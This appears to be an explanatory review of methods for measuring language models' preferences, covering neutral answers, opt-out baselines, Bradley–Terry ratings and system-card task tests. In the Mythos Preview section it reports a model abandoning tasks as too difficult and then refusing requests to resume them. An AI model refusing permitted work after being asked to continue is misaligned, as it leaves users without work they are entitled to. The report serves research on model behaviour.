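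GPT-4o's midpoint answers erased every difference between countries, but the model doesn't seem to choose midpoints in general. In another part of the same study, five models, including GPT-4o, compared pairs of job applicants' cover letters on a scale with the same "No preference" in the middle, and their ratings varied widely. The models also rated letters one at a time on scales of four, five and six points, of which only the five-point scale has a midpoint. Switching scales shifted the average ratings detectably on five of six cultural dimensions, but the shifts were small: the standard deviation of the averages across the three scales was at most 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1.

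*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a similarly small effect in tests of social bias. Adding "Skip" to the permitted answers rarely changed a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and when models didn't skip, their answers closely resembled those they gave when forced to choose. How often a model chose "Skip" also had almost no relation to how unequally it treated different groups, so a high neutrality rate is poor evidence that a model has no preference. In the country experiment the rate was 100 per cent, so there were no other answers that could reveal a preference.

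### Neutral answers about values and about cases

Mahajan and colleagues examined the use of forced choices to compare what a model says it values with what it chooses. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair in both orders, using five question templates, for a total of 1,200 questions per model. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, must choose between two actions. Each action is labeled with the values it supports, so a model that reports a lie might score a win for truthfulness and a loss for care. The researchers converted these wins and losses into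 Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

They asked both the stated questions and the dilemmas in two ways, first as forced choices and then with "equal" and "depends" added as options. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the replies. On the stated questions, even the most decisive model gave neutral answers 48.2 per cent of the time. The models differed more on the dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked an action, while some 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers almost every time. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered "equal" in about 70 per cent of cases.

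The researchers then dropped all neutral answers, ranked the 16 values from what was left, and compared the stated ranking with the revealed one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n values without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

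| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's position typically differs by nearly six places between the two rankings. At 0.7, the typical difference is between three and four places. Llama 3.1 405B appears to barely act on its stated values when the stated questions force a choice, but it looks fairly consistent when they allow neutral answers.

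The answer options offered also affected whether more capable models had higher correlations. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, they did when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (ρ = 0.58, p = 0.02), but there was no such relationship under the other two set-ups. The positive result was fragile, because an ordinary linear correlation on the same data was not statistically significant.

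### How dropping neutral answers selects the easy pairs

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out weak comparisons and leaving the strong preferences. They dropped these answers because keeping them would fill the rankings with ties. Dropping them is reasonable for testing whether a model acts on its firmest priorities. But a higher correlation doesn't mean that the model is more consistent overall, because the sample no longer includes the hard comparisons.

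Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness, privacy and care above creativity, but has no settled order among the first three. When forced to rank all four, it happens to give the order truthfulness, privacy, care, creativity. Its choices in dilemmas give the order privacy, care, truthfulness, creativity. The correlation between these two rankings is 0.4.

If the model can answer "it depends" in the stated questions, it does so for the three close pairs, and the researcher drops them. Truthfulness, privacy and care each win their one remaining comparison, against creativity, so they tie for first place. The correlation rises to 0.77, although the model's views and its behaviour in the dilemmas have not changed. The two rankings now agree mainly because both put creativity last.

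Dropping answers can also distort the ranking. A value that wins its only decisive comparison, perhaps against a weak rival, has a win rate of 100 per cent and will rank above a value that wins nine out of ten.

Models that are neutral nearly all the time leave very few decisive answers to analyse. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 stated questions, so a neutrality rate of 90 per cent leaves about 15 decisive answers per value, and a rate of 99 per cent leaves one or two. Mahajan and colleagues excluded a model from the correlations only if its neutrality rate was above 99 per cent, and they acknowledge that the remaining choices provide only a weak signal. The collapse in the last row of the table may therefore be poor evidence about whether these models act on their values.

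Two further calculations would help explain the rise and the collapse in correlation. The first would use a model's forced answers on only those pairs where it was decisive when a neutral answer was available. If the correlation rises just as much, the selection of pairs explains the improvement. The second would randomly discard forced dilemma answers until as few remain as in the neutral condition. If the correlation collapses there too, the shortage of data is enough to explain the collapse.

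A correlation based on decisive answers should be reported with the neutrality rate and the number of answers behind each value. The neutral answers are worth analysing too. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced comparisons treat a choice made under conflict as if the person endorsed it as fully as a decisive judgement. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, indecision about particular cases reveals indecision between the general rules behind them. In one of its examples, from interviews about organ donation, a participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20 more.

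### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models choices of this kind and compared their answers with existing data from people. In each choice, two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The patients can differ in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, and how many dependent children they have. Of the 14 pairs, nine differ in only one of these respects and five involve a trade-off.

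The researchers offered three answers for each pair of patients: patient A, "Flip a coin", and patient B. They showed each model the pairs in the same order the human participants saw them and kept the model's earlier answers in the conversation. They repeated the whole series 60 times per model at a temperature of 1.

People chose the coin at a fairly even rate across the pairs. The models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models did, but still far less than people did. The models were also more uniform when they had to pick a patient. People went against the majority choice 17.3 per cent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent for the models.

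A model might avoid the coin flip only because it is a lottery, so the researchers replaced it with four other neutral answers in turn: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models still rarely chose the neutral answer under any wording, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

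One apparent exception came at a temperature of 2, when GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 almost always flipped the coin. But at that setting they often wrote gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision. A neutrality rate near 100 per cent can evidently come from a model that isn't working properly.

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach models to hesitate. They took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four open-weight models on the first 30 from each person (3,960 examples), and tested how well the models predicted the other ten. Before fine-tuning, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, and their overall accuracy rose by 13 to 21 percentage points. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, went from 45.2 to 65.8 per cent.

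More than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips came on pairs where the person had picked a patient. When the person had flipped the coin, the models failed to do so more than 75 per cent of the time. The models had learned that people sometimes hesitate, but not much about when they do. A researcher who looked only at the neutrality rate would have seen an improvement and missed this mismatch.

Some of these errors were probably unavoidable. The models were given information about the two patients but not about the person deciding, and people differ in how readily they choose to flip a coin. If three people in ten would flip it for a certain pair, no model could identify those three from the patients alone. In support of this explanation, a small neural network trained on the pooled decisions predicted 66.6 per cent of answers correctly, while separate networks, each trained on 20 decisions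 from one person, reached 76.1 per cent. These figures come from somewhat different tests, but they suggest that a person's past choices help predict their other choices. However, showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions in the prompt brought little or no consistent improvement.

### Why models say "it depends" but won't flip a coin

Mahajan and colleagues and Dickerson and colleagues found that models gave neutral answers at different rates. The choice of models may explain some of this difference. Llama models, for example, were comparatively decisive in both studies. But Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70 per cent of cases in *Mind the Gap*, while in the other study, before fine-tuning, it never chose to flip a coin when allocating a kidney. Something about the questions must therefore matter as well.

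One difference is that *Mind the Gap* asks about abstract values, whereas the kidney study describes particular patients. Whether privacy should outrank protection "in general" depends on the case, so a neutral answer is often sensible. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some models were also neutral in nearly all of the concrete dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*.

The kidney pairs may be easier than those dilemmas. In most of them the patients differ in only one number, and a simple rule such as "save the younger patient" is enough to choose between them. Dickerson and colleagues also tested harder pairs, chosen because they divide people, but the models could only answer patient A or patient B, so whether they would flip a coin in those cases is untested.

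Chat history might also explain the gap, since a model that has already picked a patient several times might continue the pattern. Dickerson and colleagues checked this by asking each question in a fresh conversation. Three models used the coin slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped it for two pairs in which the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one such pair. The effect was far too small to close the gap. Changing the order of the questions or swapping the patients made almost no difference.

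The wording remains a plausible cause. "It depends" sounds like a thoughtful, complete answer to a moral question and commits the model to nothing, whereas a coin flip decides who lives. In the kidney study, the closest option to "it depends" was "I need more information", which models rarely used. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the two phrases aren't equivalent, because asking for more information admits that the model can't yet answer. Neither study offered "it depends" for the kidney pairs or a coin flip for the dilemmas.

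Several other explanations are untested:

- The kidney prompt tells the model that a patient who misses out will probably die, which may make any neutral answer look irresponsible.
- In *Mind the Gap*, GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies, and it may have counted some hesitant choices as "depends". The kidney study asked for an answer in a fixed format.
- A model that answers "depends" to a dilemma may want a third course of action. Choi and colleagues adapted about half of their dilemmas from the same collection, and models often took a compromise when they could.

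Giving the same models both sets of questions with both sets of neutral answers would separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. Gemma 3 4B would be a good model to test first. If it chose "it depends" for the kidney patients but still did not choose to flip a coin in the dilemmas, the wording would explain most of the disagreement. If it kept choosing a patient under every wording, the disagreement would have to come from the cases themselves or from how the prompt presents them. Adding questions with a known correct answer would show whether the model can use each neutral answer at all. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) takes this approach by stating in the prompt that a user is indifferent, then changing only the instruction and the available answers.

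## Letting a model turn down both tasks

When researchers ask a model to choose between two tasks, they can also offer an opt-out, which lets it do neither. A forced choice can't show whether the model wanted to do either task. A model that would rather write a poem than sort a list may be willing to do both, or it may dislike both and find the poem slightly less bad. If it would also rather sort the list than do nothing, the second explanation is unlikely.

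Researchers offer the opt-out in two ways. Some add an item such as "Do nothing" to the pool of tasks, so it appears as one of the two options in some comparisons. Others let the model answer "neither" to any pair.

### Doing nothing as the zero point

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into ratings. It resembles the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, but with one number per option and a simpler curve. If r(x) is the rating of task x, the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

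P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(y) − r(x)])

Only the difference between the two ratings matters. Adding five to every rating would leave every prediction the same, so the researcher has to decide where zero goes. If the pool includes an opt-out, the researcher can fix its rating at 0, and the formula for a task against the opt-out becomes

P(x ≻ opt-out) = 1 / (1 + exp[−r(x)])

The language model chooses a task rated 2 over opting out about 88 per cent of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88. It chooses a task rated 0 half the time and a task rated −2 about 12 per cent of the time. A negative rating means that the model usually opts out rather than doing the task.

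Without an opt-out, a ranking can't show how willing a model is to do any of the work. The table gives invented ratings for two models.

| Task | Willing model's rating | Chosen over doing nothing | Reluctant model's rating | Chosen over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | 3 | 95% | −1 | 27% |
| Proofread a letter | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| Sort a list | 1 | 73% | −3 | 5% |

Both models choose the poem over the letter 73 per cent of the time and over the list 88 per cent of the time. A study that offered only these three tasks would find no difference between the models.

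Negative ratings are harder to interpret in studies that don't let a model turn down both tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a series of forced choices and had them start on whichever task they picked. In one experiment, which used professional tasks from different industries, real estate, retail and finance received negative ratings. But the fitting method sets the average rating at zero, so a negative rating means that a task is less popular than the average task in the set. The models might still have preferred every task in the set to doing nothing.

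In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The researchers call this tedium aversion. Both options always required some work, so the experiment doesn't show whether any model would have chosen to do none.

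An opt-out doesn't give an absolute measure of how much a model likes a task, either. Post-training rewards models for being helpful, so a model may treat doing nothing as a failure. This would raise the rating of every task relative to the opt-out, including tasks the model has no other reason to choose.

### The test on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic included opt-outs in a test of Claude Opus 4's preferences, described in the model's May 2025 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model). The researchers generated tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact (positive, neutral or negative). They added several opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction", and several free-choice tasks, such as "Do anything you like". They showed the model two items at a time, told it to complete the one it preferred, and computed Elo ratings over 75 rounds.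 They set the zero point at the average rating of the opt-outs. Anthropic reported the results as percentages, without the total number of tasks.

Harm had the largest effect. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2 per cent rated below the opt-outs, compared with 7.9 per cent of the tasks with a positive impact. Of the positive and neutral tasks combined, 90 per cent rated above the opt-outs. Opus 4 also tended to favour easier tasks, but showed no consistent preference between topics or types of task.

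Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 prefers most of the tasks users give it to opting out, since few real requests are harmful. This conclusion depends on the zero point, because a ranking alone can't show that a model prefers any task to doing nothing. It also depends on how well the generated tasks represent real requests. Averaging the opt-outs complicates the conclusion further, because a model might mind ending a conversation more than doing nothing, or the reverse.

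Opus 4 also preferred free-choice tasks to ordinary ones, which may indicate that it values autonomy, according to the card. A simpler explanation is that "Do anything you like" lets the model pick its favourite task, so a model with any preferences has reason to rate it above most specific tasks. The instruction also allows a very short answer, which would suit a model that prefers easy work.

The same card describes a test in which Opus 4 could end a conversation. Another Claude model played 850 simulated users in 18 categories, and the researchers counted how often Opus 4 left before the seventh turn. It left most often when conversations involved harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often when they were about coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts. These results broadly agree with the ratings, and they don't depend on how the model compares descriptions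 of two tasks.

### How the test changed in 2026

The two 2026 system cards in the table each report a task-preference test on at least 3,600 tasks, but neither mentions an opt-out baseline in its account of that test.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Not stated | 3,600 | 3,640, plus sets of matched tasks |
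| Rounds of comparison | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Point of comparison | Average of the opt-outs | Other tasks | Other tasks, and a fixed reference set |
| Harm | Most harmful tasks below the opt-outs | Lowest-rated tasks all harmful | Lowest-rated tasks all harmful |
| Difficulty | Leaned towards easier tasks | Favoured harder tasks | Slightly favoured harder tasks, except the hardest |
| Freedom | Preferred free-choice tasks | Favoured tasks with more agency | Favoured control over the result and, slightly, the method |

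Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview based 3,170 of its tasks on real patterns of use. The other 430 covered less common subjects, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose what to explore. The researchers ran the comparisons as a Swiss tournament, which mostly pairs items with similar records. Harmful tasks would therefore often have been paired with other harmful tasks, and the card doesn't explain how the researchers scored a reply that refused both tasks.

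The new tasks alone probably don't explain the change in the preference for difficulty. The researchers tested four Claude models on the same tasks, and the correlation between a task's rating and its difficulty appeared to be higher for more capable models. They interpret this as a preference for substantive over trivial work.

They also reworded the question in several ways. In one version, they told Mythos Preview that other agents would complete whatever it left in a shared queue, so passing over a task would not leave it undone. Most rewordings produced similar ratings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. When they asked which task was most helpful, the correlation with the model's usual preferences fell to 0.48. This suggests the model was not simply choosing the task it considered most useful to the user.

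According to the same card, several people using Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it had abandoned a task, saying that the work was too difficult and that it didn't wish to continue, and then refused further requests to resume. Anthropic believes these may be more than isolated incidents. They are consistent with the high ratings for difficult tasks, because a model can prefer a hard problem to an easy one and still prefer to stop rather than struggle with it for a long time. Offering the missing opt-out alongside difficult tasks, both at the start and after some failed attempts, would show how common this is.

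Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds a test that varies one property of a task while keeping the others the same. This can show, for instance, whether a model chooses a task because it is difficult or because difficult tasks also tend to be inventive. The test measures how often the model chooses each version over the same set of reference tasks. But a version chosen in half its comparisons is only as popular as a typical reference task, and the test doesn't show whether the model would rather do either task than do nothing.

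The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its welfare assessment contained few surprises.

### Refusals in free text and in a fixed format

An independent follow-up posted online tested how much the answer format matters. It used twelve tasks with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten were examples published in the system card, five from the tasks Opus 4 rated highest and five from those it rated lowest. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experimenter worded each comparison in five ways and asked the models only to choose a task, not to carry it out.

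In one format, the model could write freely, so it could turn down both options in any comparison. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, recorded which option the first model had picked, if any. In the other format, called structured output, the software accepted only a reply that named one of the two options.

The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry model with the rating for "Do nothing" set to zero. Each task's rating had the same sign for both language models and in both formats, so both models rated the same tasks above doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings often differed, sometimes by more than the margins of error.

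In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which made the ratings of those tasks much less certain. Five disliked tasks form ten pairs. If a model refuses all ten, the only evidence about those tasks comes from comparisons with options it likes better. A task that loses nearly all of these comparisons must have a low rating, but the losses don't show how low. Structured output fills in the missing comparisons, but it records a preference where the model would have refused to choose.

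The refusals themselves contain information that this analysis doesn't use. If a model may answer "neither" to every pair, researchers can extend the Bradley–Terry formula by treating the opt-out as a third option with a rating of 0:

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x)] + exp[r(y)])

The extended formula predicts that the model will answer "neither" 79 per cent of the time when both tasks are rated −2, and 6 per cent of the time when both are rated 2. In structured output, the model would choose evenly between the two tasks in either pair, and only the comparisons that include "Do nothing" would show the difference between the pairs. The formula assumes that a model answers "neither" because both tasks are unattractive, but that isn't always the reason.

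### When two acceptable tasks become one unacceptable job

The experimenter also offered sequences of two tasks, using structured output only. A sequence's rating roughly tracked the sum of its two tasks' ratings, though the fit was far from perfect. For Haiku 4.5, many single tasks rated above the opt-out, but sequences of those same tasks rated below it.

Suppose two tasks each have a rating of 1, so Haiku chooses each one over doing nothing 73 per cent of the time. If ratings added up, the sequence of both tasks would have a rating of 2, and Haiku would choose it over doing nothing 88 per cent of the time. If the sequence instead has a rating of −1, Haiku chooses it 27 per cent of the time.

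This can be coherent. Someone may enjoy cooking one dinner and still prefer an evening off to cooking two. In that case, whether a task is "better than doing nothing" depends on how much work the option already includes, and a positive rating for a single task is weak evidence about a day's worth of them. The Opus 4 result has the same limitation, because the model preferred most tasks to opting out when offered them one at a time.

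The zero point may also have moved. "Do nothing" may look like a failure to help when the alternative is one short request, but more like a sensible reply when the alternative is a long list of work. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they are all measured relative to the opt-out.

The experimenter could also ask Haiku to choose between the first task alone and the two-task sequence. If Haiku prefers the single task, then the second task is a burden, and its choices fit a consistent order, with one task first, no tasks second and two tasks last. If it prefers the sequence, its choices form a strict cycle, since it would take two tasks over one, one over none, and none over two.

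### Comparing different models from the same zero

The opt-out is also useful for comparing models, as the willing and reluctant models in the first table show. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used it when testing how a model's expectations about people affect its behaviour. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on four sets of synthetic documents describing the same uses of AI. Each set attributed a different motive to users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing their own goals, or simply completing a task. In a test of preferences among tasks, the researchers fixed the opt-out at zero utility.

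Without this zero, if training made one copy less willing to do every task by the same amount, the change would go unnoticed because the copy's ranking of the tasks would stay the same. But the method assumes that doing nothing has the same value to every copy. If training made one copy more averse to leaving a user without an answer, this would appear in the ratings as greater enthusiasm for all the tasks.

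Kumar and colleagues also found that the copy trained on descriptions of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2 per cent. If that copy turned down a harmless task, it might have done so because it attributed bad intentions to the user, not because of the work itself.

### Three readings of a declined pair

A model may decline a pair because it dislikes both tasks, because its safety training leads it to refuse both, or because it can't choose between them. Asking about each task separately, with an opt-out available, is a good first step in telling these reasons apart.

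| Reading | Each task offered alone | What should change the answer to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of both | The model opts out | A shorter or more interesting version of one task |
| Safety refusal | The model refuses or opts out | Removing the harm from one task |
| Indecision | The model accepts either task | A much better version of one task, or an instruction to do a particular one |

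If a model accepts each task alone but declines both when they are offered together, neither dislike nor a safety refusal explains the answer well. The extended Bradley–Terry formula can't explain it either, because under it, adding an acceptable task makes "neither" less likely. The model might be undecided, or it might value the two tasks equally and not want to pick between them. Improving one task would help distinguish these two possibilities, as in the small improvement argument.

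Dislike and safety refusals are harder to separate in the existing results, because nearly all the tasks that Claude models rated lowest were harmful. Safety training would produce low ratings for these tasks whether or not it also gave the model anything like an aversion. Anthropic describes Opus 4's avoidance of harm as a robust preference that might matter for the model's welfare. The early exits from harmful conversations support the claim that the avoidance is robust, but they don't show that it is more than a trained refusal.

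One of Haiku 4.5's free-text replies reads clearly as a safety refusal. Offered two requests for extremist or hateful material, Haiku declined both as seriously harmful. It wrote that it had no hidden preference between bad options and that it suspected the requests were a test of whether it would cooperate. A researcher who coded this reply as a tie would treat a refusal to compare the tasks as a judgement that they were equal.

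Harmless but unpopular tasks would give clearer evidence of dislike. The 7.9 per cent of positive-impact tasks that Opus 4 rated below the opt-outs could be tested first, since safety rules are unlikely to explain many of those ratings. Tasks from Wang and colleagues' experiments could also be used. Besides avoiding tedious work, all 20 of their models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Adding an opt-out would show whether the models merely prefer other questions or would rather not answer at all. If a model accepted 5 temperature conversions but chose to do nothing when offered 160, the amount of work would be a much more plausible explanation than a safety rule.

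## Checking that a model can use the option correctly

A model that never answers "neither" may find at least one task in every pair worth doing, or it may avoid neutral answers even when they are plainly right. The same uncertainty applies to the models that hardly ever chose a coin flip to decide who got a kidney. Resolving it requires questions with a known correct answer. Nobody knows the correct answers for a model's own preferences, so researchers write someone else's preferences into the prompt and ask about that person.

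Suppose a prompt states that Ana prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care which mug she gets. A model should answer "tea" when asked about the drink and "no preference" when asked about the mug. Naming a mug or answering "no preference" about the drink is a mistake that anyone can verify from the prompt.

### Two error rates

These mistakes need separate rates because models that make opposite mistakes can have the same overall accuracy. The false choice rate is the share of questions with no determined answer on which the model names an option anyway. The false abstention rate is the share of questions with a determined answer on which the model gives a neutral answer. A model that answers "can't decide" to everything has a false choice rate of zero and a false abstention rate of 100 per cent. A model that always names an option, and names the right one when there is one, has the opposite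 rates. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, both models would score 50 per cent.

The two rates also show how far a neutrality rate can mislead. Let u be the share of pairs in a study for which a neutral answer is correct, c the false choice rate and a the false abstention rate. The expected neutrality rate N is

N = u(1 − c) + (1 − u)a

which rearranges to

u = (N − a) / (1 − c − a)

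If a model gives neutral answers 40 per cent of the time, with c at 10 per cent and a at 20 per cent, then neutrality is right for only about 29 per cent of the pairs. If c and a sum to 1, the model is neutral equally often whether or not it should be, so its neutrality rate can't be used to estimate u. The correction assumes that the model's error rates on the control questions also hold for the study's own questions, which is often doubtful.

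### Following a chain of preferences

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang ran a large test of this kind in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They call a question determined if the stated preferences imply exactly one answer, and undetermined otherwise. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, with 30 runs per question type. On an undetermined question, a model scored a point only if it indicated that no answer followed.

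Some of the questions use a partial order, a set of preferences that may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose a model knows four things about Ana:

- She prefers tea to coffee.
- She prefers coffee to juice.
- She prefers juice to cola.
- She prefers tea to water.

She prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to cola. The question of whether she prefers tea to cola is therefore determined, because transitivity implies that she does.

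Ana's statements don't settle whether she prefers coffee to water. They rank coffee above juice and juice above cola, but nothing links coffee down to water, and they don't rank water above anything. Two full rankings that fit all four statements confirm this: tea, water, coffee, juice, cola; and tea, coffee, juice, cola, water. Water is above coffee in the first and below it in the second, so the correct answer is "not enough information".

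Choosing coffee over water because coffee beats two other drinks and water beats none gives the wrong answer under the first ranking, which is consistent with everything Ana said.

The actual questions were much larger, with 100 items and up to 150 stated preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 150 preferences, where the determined questions required a chain of length nine. The models answered freely in one format and chose from a list that included "not enough information" in the other.

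| Model | Chain exists, free answer | No chain, free answer | Chain exists, listed answers | No chain, listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 97 | 10 | 100 |

Listing the neutral answer helped Gemini without any drawback. It also stopped Claude from choosing where no chain existed, but Claude then overused the answer, and its accuracy where a chain did exist fell from 100 to 33 per cent. With 30 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure is about 19 to 51 per cent, so chance doesn't explain the fall. If all of Claude's errors there were abstentions, its neutrality rate on a set of such pairs would be at least 67 per cent even if every pair had a determined answer. In the free format, the rate would be zero even if no pair had a determined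 answer.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS missed most of the chains, though a test with only undetermined questions would have made them look careful. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the misses to the models ending their search too early and concluding that nothing connects the two items. Both models found every chain of length three among the same 150 preferences, so they could handle the question when the search was short. Researchers testing whether a model can use a neutral answer should therefore keep the reasoning easy, because otherwise a failure may only show that the puzzle was hard.

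When Claude wrongly chose an item in the free format, it usually compared how many items each option beat or lost to, a method similar to the coffee shortcut. Gemini used that method less often. It sometimes answered as if the prompt contained a typing error, and sometimes wrote that there was no chain but picked an item anyway.

### A rule that nobody stated

A complete ranking of single items can leave a choice between bundles open. Suppose Ben ranks pizza first, then sushi, curry and soup. He should prefer pizza and curry to sushi and soup, because he ranks pizza above sushi and curry above soup. But his ranking doesn't determine whether he prefers pizza and soup to sushi and curry. It is consistent with the four dishes being worth 10, 6, 5 and 2, which makes pizza and soup better by 12 to 11. It is also consistent with values of 10, 9, 8 and 1, which make sushi and curry better by 17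 to 11.

On questions like this, all four models nearly always picked the bundle containing the top-ranked item. This is a lexicographic rule, which compares the best items first and the next ones only to break a tie. The rule accounted for at least 80 per cent of answers for every model and every type of ranking tested. The models still followed it when the bundle with the best item contained nothing else and the alternative contained more than 20 items. They understood the task, since they correctly answered nearly all of the questions where the ranking did determine the better bundle.

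Someone ordering dinner for Ben might reasonably use the same rule, as long as they admitted it was a guess. Hosseini and colleagues re-examined the models' answers and found that, depending on the model, 70 to 100 per cent applied the rule without saying so, and at most 17 per cent presented it as an assumption. Giving credit for the openly stated assumptions barely narrowed the gap between determined and undetermined questions.

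An unstated rule like this would be hard to detect in an ordinary preference study. A lexicographic ordering is complete and transitive, and it doesn't depend on which bundle comes first, so a model that applied it would pass the usual tests for order effects and cycles and appear to have firm preferences.

Warnings in the prompt mostly replaced one error with the other. After a general warning that preferences may not imply an answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 0 to 80 per cent on undetermined bundle questions but fell from 100 to 43 per cent on determined ones. Gemini changed in much the same way. Worked examples helped more, but only with the same kind of question. Examples about items missing from a list raised Claude's accuracy on missing-item questions from 0 to 97 per cent, while examples about bundles left it at 0. Control questions about missing facts are therefore a poor predictor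 of how a model will handle options it can't rank.

The study also included explicit ties. Suppose someone ranks apples first, then pears and plums together, then figs. Whether pears belong to their top two is uncertain, because pears and plums share second and third place. When the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" on 63 per cent of such questions, Claude on 40, GPT-OSS on 30 and Gemini on none. In another version, the models had to list the top items first and then answer only "yes" or "no". They answered "yes" at least 90 per cent of the time, even though both answers were equally good.

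### "None of the above"

In another part of the study, models had to pick a valid solution from several proposed ones. One task was to pair up members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. When rankings contain ties, the stricter versions of this requirement can be impossible to satisfy, so some lists of proposals contained no valid solution and the correct answer was "none of the above".

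GPT-5.2 abstained on 61 per cent of the impossible problems, Gemini on 59, GPT-OSS on 56 and Claude on 3. No model abstained when a valid solution was on the list, so the false abstention rate was zero. The false choice rate ranged from 39 to 97 per cent, and the wrong choices were nearly always solutions that met a weaker version of the requirement.

So Claude overused "not enough information" in the partial orders and almost never used "none of the above" here. Neither test alone is enough to call it too cautious or too decisive. The difference may come as much from the problems as from the wording, since Claude was the weakest of the four at this kind of matching and may not have noticed that the near misses were invalid. Either way, researchers should estimate the two error rates with the same neutral answer and the same sort of question that they plan to use in the study.

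### Stating outright that someone is indifferent

In most of these questions, a model has to work out that the information it has been given doesn't settle the answer. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, removes that step by stating the indifference outright. It concerns simulated users, where a researcher describes a person and has the model choose on that person's behalf. One description might say that the user prefers variable outcomes to stable ones and is indifferent between vivid and muted colours. The model then faces a choice between a bright tangerine phone case and a dull pewter one.

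The researchers put the same description and options into three task frames:

- **Report:** the model identifies which colour preference the description states, with "indifferent" and "not stated" among the answers.
- **Forced choice:** the model picks the case that best matches the user's preference.
- **Indifference allowed:** the model can pick a case, answer that the user is indifferent, or answer that the description doesn't give enough information.

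Either case is acceptable in the forced choice, and the model needn't pick each one half the time. But the user's risk preference should not affect the choice. The researchers therefore varied only that preference in the description and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. They counted a shift of more than 15 percentage points as a failure.

Six open-weight models answered 40 questions about colour or sound in all three frames. The models identified the stated indifference at least 89 per cent of the time on average. Yet in 161 of the 240 combinations of model and question, the model reported the indifference with at least 90 per cent accuracy but failed the forced choice. Asking a model to repeat what the prompt states is therefore not an adequate check.

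A larger forced-choice test covered 477 scenarios and five models. When the description stated that the user had no preference, each model failed between 37.7 and 76.3 per cent of the scenarios. When it gave a definite preference, no model failed more than 3.6 per cent. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. A definite preference is easier to follow because the model only has to pick the option that matches it.

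Adding "indifferent" to the possible answers helped some models much more than others. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each model gave this answer on colour questions when the description said the user was indifferent. The questions in the second set are newly written.

| Model | First set (20 questions) | Second set (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.5 | 34.6 |
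| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.5 | 99.4 |
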